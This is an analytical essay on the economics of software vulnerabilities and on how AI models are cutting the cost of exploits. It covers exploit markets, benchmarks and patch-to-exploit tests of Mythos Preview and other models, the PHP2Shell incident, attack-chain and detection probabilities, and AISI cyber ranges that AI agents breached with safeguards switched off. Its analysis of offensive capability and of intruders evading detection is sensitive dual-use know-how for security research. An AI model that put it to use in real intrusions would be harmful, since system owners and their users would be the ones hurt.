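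The statistical effects are modest. After adjusting for users' countries, habits and exposure to attack, each extra year between the two attacks was associated with about 9% fewer machines receiving that pair. The number was about 37% lower if the second vulnerability was easy to exploit, which Allodi and colleagues attribute to attackers needing fewer victims to recover a smaller cost. It was about 27% higher if the second vulnerability had a high impact, meaning it gives the attacker extensive control. If that impact also exceeded the first vulnerability's, that higher number fell by about 19%.

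All of these effects have the sign the model predicts, but in a sample this large, even tiny effects are statistically significant. The model's own variables explain less than 2% of the variation in the number of machines attacked, and adding the facts about users raises this to 13%. The 37% figure is also weak evidence that attackers prefer easy vulnerabilities, because the data contain only vulnerabilities that somebody exploited. I find the slow turnover much more convincing than the regressions.

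Another possible reason for the slow turnover is that only a handful of people could write good exploits and they were too busy to write more. Allodi and colleagues doubt this, because sellers in underground markets were competing with one another. Either way, working exploits were much scarcer than holes, and cheap AI labour could relieve a shortage of skill as well as lower the cost of writing exploits.

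### Inside a Russian exploit market

Allodi had watched one of these markets, a prominent Russian one, from the inside after first getting access in 2011. Allodi lost access in 2013, when the administrators reacted to a member's arrest by expelling all inactive members, and spent more than six months building up an identity in related forums to get back in.

The 38 packages on offer cost between $100 and $8,000. Renting an exploit kit, which includes most of what a customer needs for a mass attack, cost about $700 on average for three weeks. Exploits sold on their own averaged about $3,000, a thousandth of Crowdfense's top offer for Chrome. One reason for the gap is that every exploit in the market targeted a vulnerability that was already public, so it worked only on unpatched machines.

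Half of the exploits sold on their own reached the market more than 75 days after the vulnerability became public, and half of those sold in kits took more than 294 days. Sellers typically released a new exploit for a given company's software about every six months. This is faster than the turnover in Symantec's records, but buyers can keep using an old exploit after a newer one goes on sale.

Price also seemed to affect what attackers used. Allodi compared the market with Symantec's reports and found that when an exploit's price doubled, the odds of seeing its vulnerability in mass attacks halved. When the number of replies to the exploit's advertisement doubled, so did the odds. These are correlations from a single market, and sellers may have charged more for exploits that they expected few people to buy. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that attackers use any hole regardless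 of cost.

### What AI has done to the cost

In early 2026, AI models could do only a little of this work. Pesoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made several hundred attempts to build exploits for Firefox, at a total cost of about $4,000. It produced two crude exploits, in a test version that lacked some of the browser's security features. Firefox's other defences would have stopped both, so the $4,000 bought no usable exploit.

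By May, Mythos Preview, the newer model behind Project Glasswing, was doing far better. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's results for the model on three benchmarks.

ExploitBench, which Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built, contains 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Each AI model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch. A program then checks how many of 16 capabilities the model achieves, from triggering the bug to running arbitrary code in the V8 process. Every model could trigger the bugs, but most got little further. Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code for 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities. No other model did so with the standard set-up, though one did so twice with its developer's own tools. In one case, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas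 the publicly known exploits depended on luck.

ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. The model receives a description of a vulnerability and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to run unauthorized code on the target. The testers switched off some of the target's protections. Mythos Preview succeeded through the intended vulnerability in 157 cases, or 17%, compared with 15 cases for Opus 4.6. In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview got in through a different vulnerability, which is broadly consistent with the maxim.

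The third benchmark, SCONE-bench, uses smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Here the model has to find the flaw as well as exploit it. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and stole a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. Among Anthropic's recent models, the simulated takings had been doubling every 0.7 months. This measure is volatile because exploiting one more high-value contract can add millions.

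These benchmarks measure success more than the price of a ready-to-use exploit. The targets had no defenders watching them, and on the first two the testers told the model where the flaw was. The benchmarks thus leave out much of the work for a spy agency that needs a secret way into a hardened phone. But the sellers in Allodi's market, too, were building exploits for vulnerabilities that were already public, so the benchmarks come fairly close to measuring the fixed cost in the work-averse model. Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

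SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that Google had found the first confirmed zero-day exploit that criminals developed with AI. It bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to use it in a mass attack, but mistakes in carrying out the plan probably disrupted it.

### Do attackers still wait?

If the fixed cost keeps falling, the prediction of slow adoption should fail first, since attackers would gain little by putting off cheap work. The preference for easy vulnerabilities should weaken as hard ones become cheaper to exploit. The rule of one exploit per version might last longer, because when a single update closes two holes, a second exploit adds few victims however little it costs. Attackers should also keep using old exploits that still work, because reusing them costs even less than developing new ones.

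In 2026, exploitation grew much more slowly than discovery. By mid-November, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been published that year, over twice the total for 2025 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). According to Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence unit, published vulnerabilities were up 105% on a year earlier, while additions to CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities were up 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Dontje (2026) of Talos, in *There's only so much code*, counted 1,415 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's October release, compared with about 100 a month before June. Attackers had exploited one of the 1,415 when the release came out.

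Defenders have used AI to find thousands of flaws in old code, which would lower the share of flaws that attackers exploit even if attackers were also speeding up. A falling share therefore doesn't prove that attackers are still averse to work. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general.

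The number of newly exploited vulnerabilities is a better test, but the results are mixed. Garrity's count for the first half of 2026 was only 10% higher than for the previous six months. About 200 vulnerabilities came under attack within a month of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) shows a bigger change. Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a two-thirds rise in the monthly rate (Jonathan Greig, The Record, 2026). *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100%, so the size of the increase depends on the comparison.

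Google attributed the rise to attackers quickly building exploits for selected high-risk vulnerabilities, and thought that AI might be helping them work backwards from patches. If so, the pattern of slow adoption is already weakening. But attackers also had about twice as many new vulnerabilities to choose from by August as in January, and some were bound to be easy to exploit. That could have raised the count even if the cost of a typical exploit had stayed the same.

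Attackers also still use old vulnerabilities. Hinton cites an analysis by Talos's Thorsten Rosendahl, *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (2026), in which more than a third of the vulnerabilities under active attack dated from 2025 or earlier. It is harder to tell whether attackers still stick to one exploit per version, because these lists count a vulnerability once, however many machines attackers used it on. To find out, somebody would have to repeat the study of Symantec's records with attacks from 2026.

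## Patches: one fix shared by everyone, and the race to install it

A patch defeats every attacker who relied on the flaw, on every machine that installs it. Old vulnerabilities stay useful to attackers because some machines never get the patch. Suppose ten criminal gangs and two intelligence services have each built an exploit for the same browser flaw, and the browser's developers don't know about any of these exploits. A researcher reports the flaw, the developers fix it, and 100 million people install the update. All twelve exploits stop working on their machines. If the repair cost $50,000, it cost a twentieth of a cent per user.

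The maxim describes one defender facing one attacker, so it leaves out the economy of scale in sharing one fix among all users. Extra fixes also add almost no work for users, since an update that closes a hundred holes takes the same restart as an update that closes one. An attacker usually has to build a separate exploit for each hole. Some exploits chain several flaws, so the attacker needs all of them to stay unpatched, and fixing any one makes the exploit fail.

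But publishing a fix also helps attackers. Anybody can compare the software before and after the patch, see what changed and work out what was wrong with the old version. An attacker who might never have found the flaw among millions of lines of code now has only the changed lines to study. People who haven't installed the patch can therefore be less safe after its release than before.

Working out how to exploit a flaw from its patch used to be slow work for specialists. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw, took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days (flaws that already have a patch) took a month or more to exploit. Someone who updated within a few weeks could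 usually expect to be in time.

### From patch to exploit in hours

Xiao and colleagues, who work with Anthropic's models, tested how much AI has shortened this work. They began with 18 security patches that Mozilla shipped in February and March 2026 for the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. Each AI model received the public change to the source code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the program from before and after the fix. It had no internet access, and the testers removed Mozilla's test for the bug because it might have revealed the answer.

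Six models had three tries at each of 18 patches. A proof of concept had to crash the old version but not the patched one, and Mythos Preview produced one for 14 of the patches. The first took about 12 minutes, and 13 were done within 40 minutes. The testers then asked the models to turn their crashes into exploits. An exploit counted only if it read a secret from a file that code in a web page should never be able to reach. Mythos Preview managed this for eight patches. The first exploit took just under an hour, including the time spent on the crash, and all eight took roughly 12 hours.

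The other test used 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026. Microsoft keeps the source code secret, so the models had to work from the compiled program, the output of standard analysis tools and Microsoft's short public notices. All 21 patched flaws could let a user with few rights gain more. Mythos Preview crashed the machine through 18 of them, for about $2,200 in usage fees. For eight, it built full exploits that gave complete control of the machine. These cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

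| Result | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crash, out of 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox: working exploit | 2 | 8 |
| Windows: crash, out of 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Windows: full exploit | 0 | 8 |

Opus 4.8, which Anthropic offers to the public, came fairly close to Mythos Preview at triggering the flaws but fell far behind at exploiting them. Mythos Preview was also more reliable. With 50 tries per Firefox patch, it produced a crash every time for seven patches, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one.

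The Windows results also cast doubt on the common practice of using exploitability ratings to decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one rated "unlikely".

### How much of the patch gap is left

The Firefox patches appeared in Mozilla's public source code a median of 19 days before the releases that contained them. During this part of the patch gap, ordinary users have no update to install. Mythos Preview's first exploit would have been ready 18 days before the patched version came out.

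Microsoft publishes the fix and the update together, but the update still takes time to reach everyone. Windows Autopatch, which manages updates for organizations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of their devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Both times are quick for the industry, where repairs often take many weeks or months.

A simple model shows who loses most when exploits arrive sooner. Suppose that the share of a fleet without the patch shrinks at a constant rate and reaches 10% on day seven. After *t* days, the share still exposed is

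10^(−*t*/7)

In a fleet that is patched promptly, an exploit that takes 30 days to build will work on only 0.005% of machines, but one that takes 12 hours will work on about 85%. In a fleet that needs a year to get down to 10% unpatched, the 30-day exploit already works on 83% of machines, so the faster one adds little. Faster exploits therefore add the most risk for owners who patch promptly and used to be safe because of it.

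Owners who patch slowly have more to fear from the falling cost of exploits. Attackers never exploited most of the flaws these owners left open, but at about $2,000 an exploit, more of those flaws become worth attacking. Xiao and colleagues worry most about industrial control systems, medical devices and other equipment that owners can rarely update.

The study has several limits. The Firefox tests used a stand-alone copy of the engine, so an attacker targeting the full browser would still have to escape the sandbox. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also left out finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, and they switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. The times come from the fastest attempts at each patch, so an attacker would have to run many attempts in parallel to match them.

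Even so, exploit development was the step that depended most on scarce experts, and a 19-day gap looks very long compared with a few hours. Mozilla has responded by issuing its small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

### A mean below zero

Mandiant estimates that attackers now exploit vulnerabilities, on average, before the patch is released, which might seem to show that defenders have already lost the race. The mean time to exploit, counted from the patch's release to attackers' first use of the vulnerability, was reportedly 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, or a week before the patch.

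The mean covers only the small minority of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, and zero-days pull it down because attackers use them before there is a patch. It therefore does not show that the owner of a typical system is already a week late when a patch comes out. Suppose that attackers exploit ten flaws, nine of them ten days after the patch and the tenth 160 days before it. The mean is (90 − 160)/10, or −7 days, although a prompt update would have stopped nine of the ten attacks.

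The mean can therefore fall because attackers work faster from patches or because they use more zero-days, and each calls for different defences. The share of vulnerabilities exploited by the day of publication is easier to interpret. Pesoli and colleagues cite VulnCheck's finding that this share was 29% among vulnerabilities with their first evidence of exploitation in 2025. For the other 71%, the first evidence came later, so many owners still had some time to act. AI seems to have contributed little to the fall up to that point, since Kutscher did not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches.

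### Bugonomics

Before anyone can install a patch, somebody has to write it. Pesoli and colleagues use the word "bugonomics" for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. They divide a defender's costs into five parts:

*C*_total = *C*_G + *C*_V + *C*_I + *C*_R + *C*_T

*C*_G is the cost of generating reports of possible flaws, and *C*_V the cost of checking them and removing duplicates. *C*_I pays for showing how much harm a flaw could do, where that is necessary to decide what to fix first. *C*_R covers preparing the repair and its tests, and *C*_T covers reviewing the repair and getting it to users. If a campaign produces *N* reports and a share π of them are genuine, the cost of each accepted fix is

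(*C*_G + *C*_V + *C*_R + *C*_T) / (*N* × π)

Here *C*_I drops out, on the assumption that the developers fix the flaw without a separate demonstration of its impact.

Cheaper AI directly lowers *C*_G, but the other costs may then make up most of the total. When Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox's code in early 2026, Anthropic submitted 112 reports, of which 22 were genuine vulnerabilities, so Mozilla had to read about five reports for each real flaw. Suppose that the search cost $10,000, that checking each report takes an expert one hour at $150 an hour, and that repairing each genuine flaw and shipping the patch takes another seven hours at the same rate. Each fix then costs about $455 for the search, $764 for the checking and $1,050 for the repair and shipping. If the search became free, the total would fall by only a fifth. If the free search also produced twice as many false alarms for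 each genuine flaw, the extra checking would cost more than the free search saved.

Attackers pay for exploits, but they don't have to pay for repairs or worry about breaking other people's programs. Anyone else who finds a flaw can still exploit it while it waits in a maintainer's queue. The maxim could therefore regain some force if AI finds flaws much faster than people can fix them.

Mozilla's experience suggests that a well-equipped defender can keep up. It reported 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had identified for Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low in severity. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources. The AI model was only one part of this effort. Mozilla built its search on existing fuzzing tools, with automated tests, a way to remove duplicates, and established procedures for tracking bugs, checking patches and preparing releases.

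Many open-source projects have none of this, and their maintainers check reports on nights and weekends. Pesoli and colleagues want companies that rely on such projects to pay for checking each report and drafting a fix before sending it. They propose judging AI campaigns by how many accepted fixes they produce per hour of a maintainer's time, because counting reports alone could reward people for adding to the queue.

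### Removing a whole class of flaws

Some changes, like the new compiler Anderson imagined, remove a whole class of flaws, including those nobody has found. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving critical components to memory-safe languages such as Rust, whose rules prevent most of the mistakes that let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. They also recommend compiler and processor protections that block a whole class of exploits. In the formula for the maxim, changing the language lowers *n*, the number of holes, while the protections lower *p*, the chance that an attacker can use each one.

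Google's figures for Android suggest that memory-safe languages can make a large difference. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, as Google wrote more of its new code in these languages. The share fell even though most of the old code stayed as it was, because memory-safety flaws are concentrated in new code and developers gradually find and fix the ones in old code.

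Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla learned from the logs of its AI's failed attacks that an earlier precaution was working. The model repeatedly tried one family of routes out of the browser's sandbox and failed because Mozilla had already locked certain built-in objects by default. Defenders rarely get to see which of their past precautions are stopping attackers.

Neither kind of change removes every flaw. A Rust program can still fail to check whether a user has permission to read a file. The foundations of a large system are also hard to change without breaking the programs that depend on it, and in PHP that difficulty helped leave a critical flaw open for about two years.

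### PHP2Shell: a secret repair and a leak

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency patches for two flaws that had been in PHP for more than a decade. The flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, under the right conditions.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why the flaws went unfixed for so long. In 2024, a developer noticed the first signs of one of them while fixing another problem. Nobody could show how to exploit it, and each proposed repair risked breaking existing programs, creating new ways to crash servers or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The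 Foundation, a non-profit that funds PHP's development, called the delay a structural failure. In bugonomic terms, the obstacle was repairing the flaw, since the developers already knew about it.

AI-assisted research ended the stalemate. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to exploit the flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Wiz, another security firm, followed on 24 August. Three finds within two weeks are what intensive searching would produce, but the coincidence is less surprising than it looks because several companies were examining PHP that summer.

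Repairing the flaws took another 71 days, and the people working on them eventually gave up their weekends. From July to mid-October, the security team published 15 vulnerabilities and also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps with the sorting, but a team member has to read every report and try to reproduce it before giving a verdict (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*).

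The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when their catalogue numbers began to circulate online. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif had also mistakenly published a video of its proof of concept, and that copies kept circulating after Calif deleted it. The developers brought the release forward by a day.

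Early the next morning, the software distributor Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance, released it to the public before the agreed time. Attackers could now study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of exploits justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the evidence did not support those reports.

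Amazon's evidence, collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), gives Lorenc some support. One of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patch, so somebody outside the project may already have known about the flaws. Amazon could not say whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. Even if the danger was real, Chainguard reduced it for its own customers by increasing it for everyone who had to wait.

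Many owners closed or restricted their websites rather than race attackers to install the patch. Greig reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and Japanese banks did the same. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to Irei (2026) in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. Taking a website offline keeps attackers from exploiting it but also deprives its owner of its use.

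### Attempts and break-ins

The first counts of attacks were alarming but gave little indication of damage. By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had succeeded so far. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Germany's cybersecurity agency in its title. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes attempts against the company's decoys from nine internet addresses, the earliest about 16 hours before the patch. Nobody could have broken into those decoys, so they could record only attempts.

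Confirmation came a few days later, when decoys run by Adel Karimi, a security specialist at Perplexity, recorded attackers running code on a vulnerable server. CISA then added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until 29 October to patch them (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*). By that date, the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes a real victim, a European government body where attackers reached password data and the secrets used in its second login step.

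The most serious report, from the security company Dream, describes an apparently Chinese campaign against one large vendor's firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea (Dream Research, *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers*, 2026). According to Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026), the attacker identified about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed them down to 240 targets and got into 24. On 22 of those, the attacker only left a way to return. From the other two, which appeared to belong to an organization affiliated with the US government, the attacker moved into the internal network and collected login details.

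This report is credible but relies mainly on one company's claims. Dream said it had recovered the attacker's logs, which recorded successful break-ins. Marcus Hutchins, an outside expert who had been tracking PHP2Shell, thought the campaign matched a known Chinese group. But CISA declined to comment, and Dream named neither the firewall's vendor nor the organization. Dream's count of 25 servers differs from the 24 firewalls in Greig's account. Dream could not determine how far the attacker got inside the network. AI tools were on the attacker's machines, but Dream had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

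If Dream is right, the campaign took considerable work. The attacker built a private exploit for particular versions of the firewall's software and needed a second vulnerability, in Linux, to gain full control. Most of the attacks came on 23 and 24 October, after the patch was released. But the firewalls ran PHP 8.0, and the PHP project issues updates only for version 8.2 and later. So their owners could not simply install the shared fix and had to depend on the vendor for one.

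Many other systems were in a similar position. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive updates. Greig also cites an estimate by Talos that about half of all vulnerable systems may never get a patch. But the hosting company DreamHost had updated its entire network by 22 October, which protected all its customers without any effort on their part.

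### Emergency or overreaction?

On 30 October, Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the world had largely averted a wave of mass website hacks. By December, security people were arguing about whether there had been much to avert, and Irei asked in a postmortem whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. Low damage alone can't settle the question, because the patches and shutdowns may have prevented the attacks people feared.

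Unpatched systems offer a better test. Hundreds of thousands of old installations apparently stayed online, yet no mass break-in had come to light by the end of October. This suggests that the difficulty of exploiting the flaws largely prevented one. Wiz knew of no public proof of concept that worked against arbitrary targets, though some of its partners had private exploits that worked against several. The computer scientist Steve Bagley explained that the attack works better on a dedicated test machine than on a busy website, where other visitors' requests interfere.

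The alarm was therefore probably greater than the immediate danger to an ordinary website, but owners could not have known this on 21 October. The danger was real for an organization that a capable attacker had singled out, and such an attacker had the resources to tailor an exploit to the organization's equipment.

The repair was also incomplete. On 26 October, the PHP Foundation disclosed a third related flaw but left its fix to a routine release, because an attack would need "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). A further release on 19 November addressed seven critical flaws, including an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Owners who had rushed to install the October patch had to update again, and attackers had a new set of changes to study.

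## After the break-in: why one hole is often not enough

An exploit for an unpatched machine usually gets an attacker into that machine and no further. The target, such as customer records, backups or the controls of a power grid, tends to be elsewhere. The attacker still has to gain wider access rights, find a way to other machines and then take or damage something, and any of these steps can fail.

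### Routes and steps

A route to the goal works only if every step on it works, which in logic is an AND. A network usually offers several routes, and the attacker needs only one of them, which is an OR. Let *Q* be the chance that a route works, which is the product of the chances of success at its steps. With *m* independent and equally hard routes, the chance of a breach is

1 − (1 − *Q*)^*m*

The maxim's formula has the same shape, with a single hole in place of each route.

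Suppose that every route has four steps and that the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. Any one route then works about 6% of the time. But if there are twenty independent routes, the chance that at least one works is 72%, so long routes don't protect a defender who leaves enough of them open.

Real routes overlap, though, and this helps the defender. Suppose all twenty end in the same step, such as getting an administrator's rights. The chance of a breach is then 47%. If the defender cuts the attacker's chance at that shared step from 50% to 5%, the chance of a breach falls below 5%, even though the sixty earlier steps are as easy as before. Making the same improvement to just one of those sixty steps instead would lower the original 47% by less than half a percentage point. To rule out a breach, the defender has to block one step on every route, which may take far fewer repairs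 than closing every hole.

Gaynor complained that the maxim makes finding, fixing and preventing bugs look like a security team's only job. People who believe it undervalue defences that assume some bugs will remain. Sandboxing, for instance, can add a step to an attacker's route, and exploit mitigations make a step less likely to succeed. Hashing passwords, which means storing them in a scrambled form, makes the stolen data less valuable to an attacker who completes every step.

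### The intruder's dilemma

An attacker who has broken in can still fail at any step by being detected. *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Richard Bejtlich, 2009) describes the maxim as the defender's dilemma, in which an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise the whole organization. It also describes the reverse, the intruder's dilemma, in which the defender needs only one sign of a break-in, such as an unfamiliar program or a login at an odd hour, to start responding. Even one compromised machine has several such signs, and the chance that somebody notices one grows as the intruder spreads to other machines.

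Bejtlich did not think this made detection easy, because defenders have to know where and when to look, and security teams often can't inspect computers that other departments own. He also conceded that in most places, once an intruder has a foothold, it is "quickly game over" elsewhere. Gaynor added that defenders who overrate their ability to detect intruders give those intruders an advantage. For example, a defender who has planned for amateurs may conclude that a system is safe enough and then be attacked by Russian military intelligence.

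### Ten steps, five tries

Suppose an attack takes ten steps, the defender has a 10% chance of noticing each one, and noticing any step ends the attack. Even if nothing else goes wrong for the attacker, the chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty steps, it would be about 12%.

But the attacker may be able to try again. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.35)^5, or about 88%. So a defender who catches nearly two-thirds of attempts will probably still lose to an attacker who keeps trying.

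That 88% assumes that getting caught costs the attacker nothing. Suppose success is worth $100,000 and each failure costs the attacker $60,000, perhaps because the defender discovers a valuable zero-day and reports it. On average, an attempt then brings in about $35,000 and loses about $39,000, so the attacker is better off not starting. The attacker breaks even when a failure costs about 54% of the prize. If a failure costs only $1,000, the attacker should keep trying.

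The figure also assumes that the defender learns nothing from earlier attempts. Suppose each caught attempt doubles the chance of noticing a step, from 10% to 20%, then 40%. The second attempt then has an 11% chance of success and the third less than 1%, so the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is about 42%. If the defender learns enough from the first attempt to block every later one, the overall chance stays at 35%.

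Some attackers seem to lose very little by getting caught. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC said that AI was making attackers more persistent and lowering their costs, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. An attacker who relies on known weaknesses has no secret exploit to lose. The defender can still learn from the attempt, though, and fixing the weakness stops the next attempt to exploit it.

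### When the alarm comes too late

An alarm helps only if somebody acts on it before the attacker finishes. If defenders can respond in time only to alarms from the first five of the ten steps, the attacker's chance of finishing rises from 35% to 59%.

In practice, defenders often notice intruders late. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that in the breaches the company investigated in 2025, the median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had gained access to an organization. Some attackers install a backdoor called Brickstorm on equipment that standard monitoring tools don't cover. If nobody monitors that equipment, taking more steps there doesn't raise the attacker's risk of being caught. Intrusions involving Brickstorm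 lasted 393 days on average, so organizations that kept their logs for the usual 90 days could no longer find out how those intruders had got in.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock up or steal data and demand payment, victims first learned of the break-in from the attackers 44% of the time. A ransom demand reveals an intruder, but the defender can rarely use it to stop the attack.

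These figures describe only breaches that Mandiant investigated, so they don't give the chance of catching an intruder. An organization that removes an intruder within minutes has little reason to hire investigators, and a breach that nobody has found can't be investigated, so the sample leaves out the defenders' quickest successes and their worst failures.

Defenders also have less time to act on a minor alarm. Some criminal groups specialize in getting in and then pass their access to others who do the damage. Mandiant found that the median time before the second group had access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original infection. A security team may therefore no longer have a working day to clean up what looks like routine malware.

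Another objection to the ten-step example is that shared credentials can remove most of the steps. Many organizations keep the accounts for their whole network in one system. Mandiant warns that using the same system for everyday work and for the platforms that run the servers and backups creates a single point of failure. An intruder who takes over one administrator's account may be able to encrypt everything at once. If only three steps remain, the chance of finishing unseen is 73%. Mandiant recommends separate login systems for the most critical platforms, which would restore some of the steps.

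Some goals take only one step. An attacker can deface a website without moving further into the network, and a flaw in a smart contract can give direct access to the money it holds. The maxim is strongest in these cases, though the defender can sometimes add a step, for example by moving a database off the internet-facing server.

### Can AI agents finish a long attack?

Until recently, AI agents were bad at long attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, or about 14 hours for a human expert. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens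 (the small pieces of text that models read and write), the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run at any token limit tested reached step 22.

By May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's other range, a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower, and did so in three of ten attempts.

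The jump from ten steps to 32 looks less sudden as a change in the success rate per step. If all the steps were equally hard, GPT-4o's average would imply a rate of about 63% per step, and Opus 4.6's about 91%. At 91%, an agent has a 5% chance of completing all 32 steps. To finish six times out of ten, it needs 98.4%. The comparison is loose, since real steps differ in difficulty and the later tests allowed up to ten times as many tokens. But it suggests that a long route can stop nearly every attempt by a fairly reliable attacker, then lose most of that protection when the attacker becomes slightly more reliable.

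AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak route for models to find, but this one had none that the designers knew of. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

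The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had spent five months building the range and had expected it to last much longer.

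Several features of the test made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows's protections. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, they in effect started with a foothold. The results therefore show much more about what happens after a break-in than about breaking in. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer possible routes but also less to search. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget or a human guide might improve them.

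The biggest gap is on the defender's side. In July, AISI acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automated protection on individual machines, but still had nobody to notice and respond to alarms. The Astra models therefore showed that they could complete a long sequence of steps, but they never had to avoid detection.

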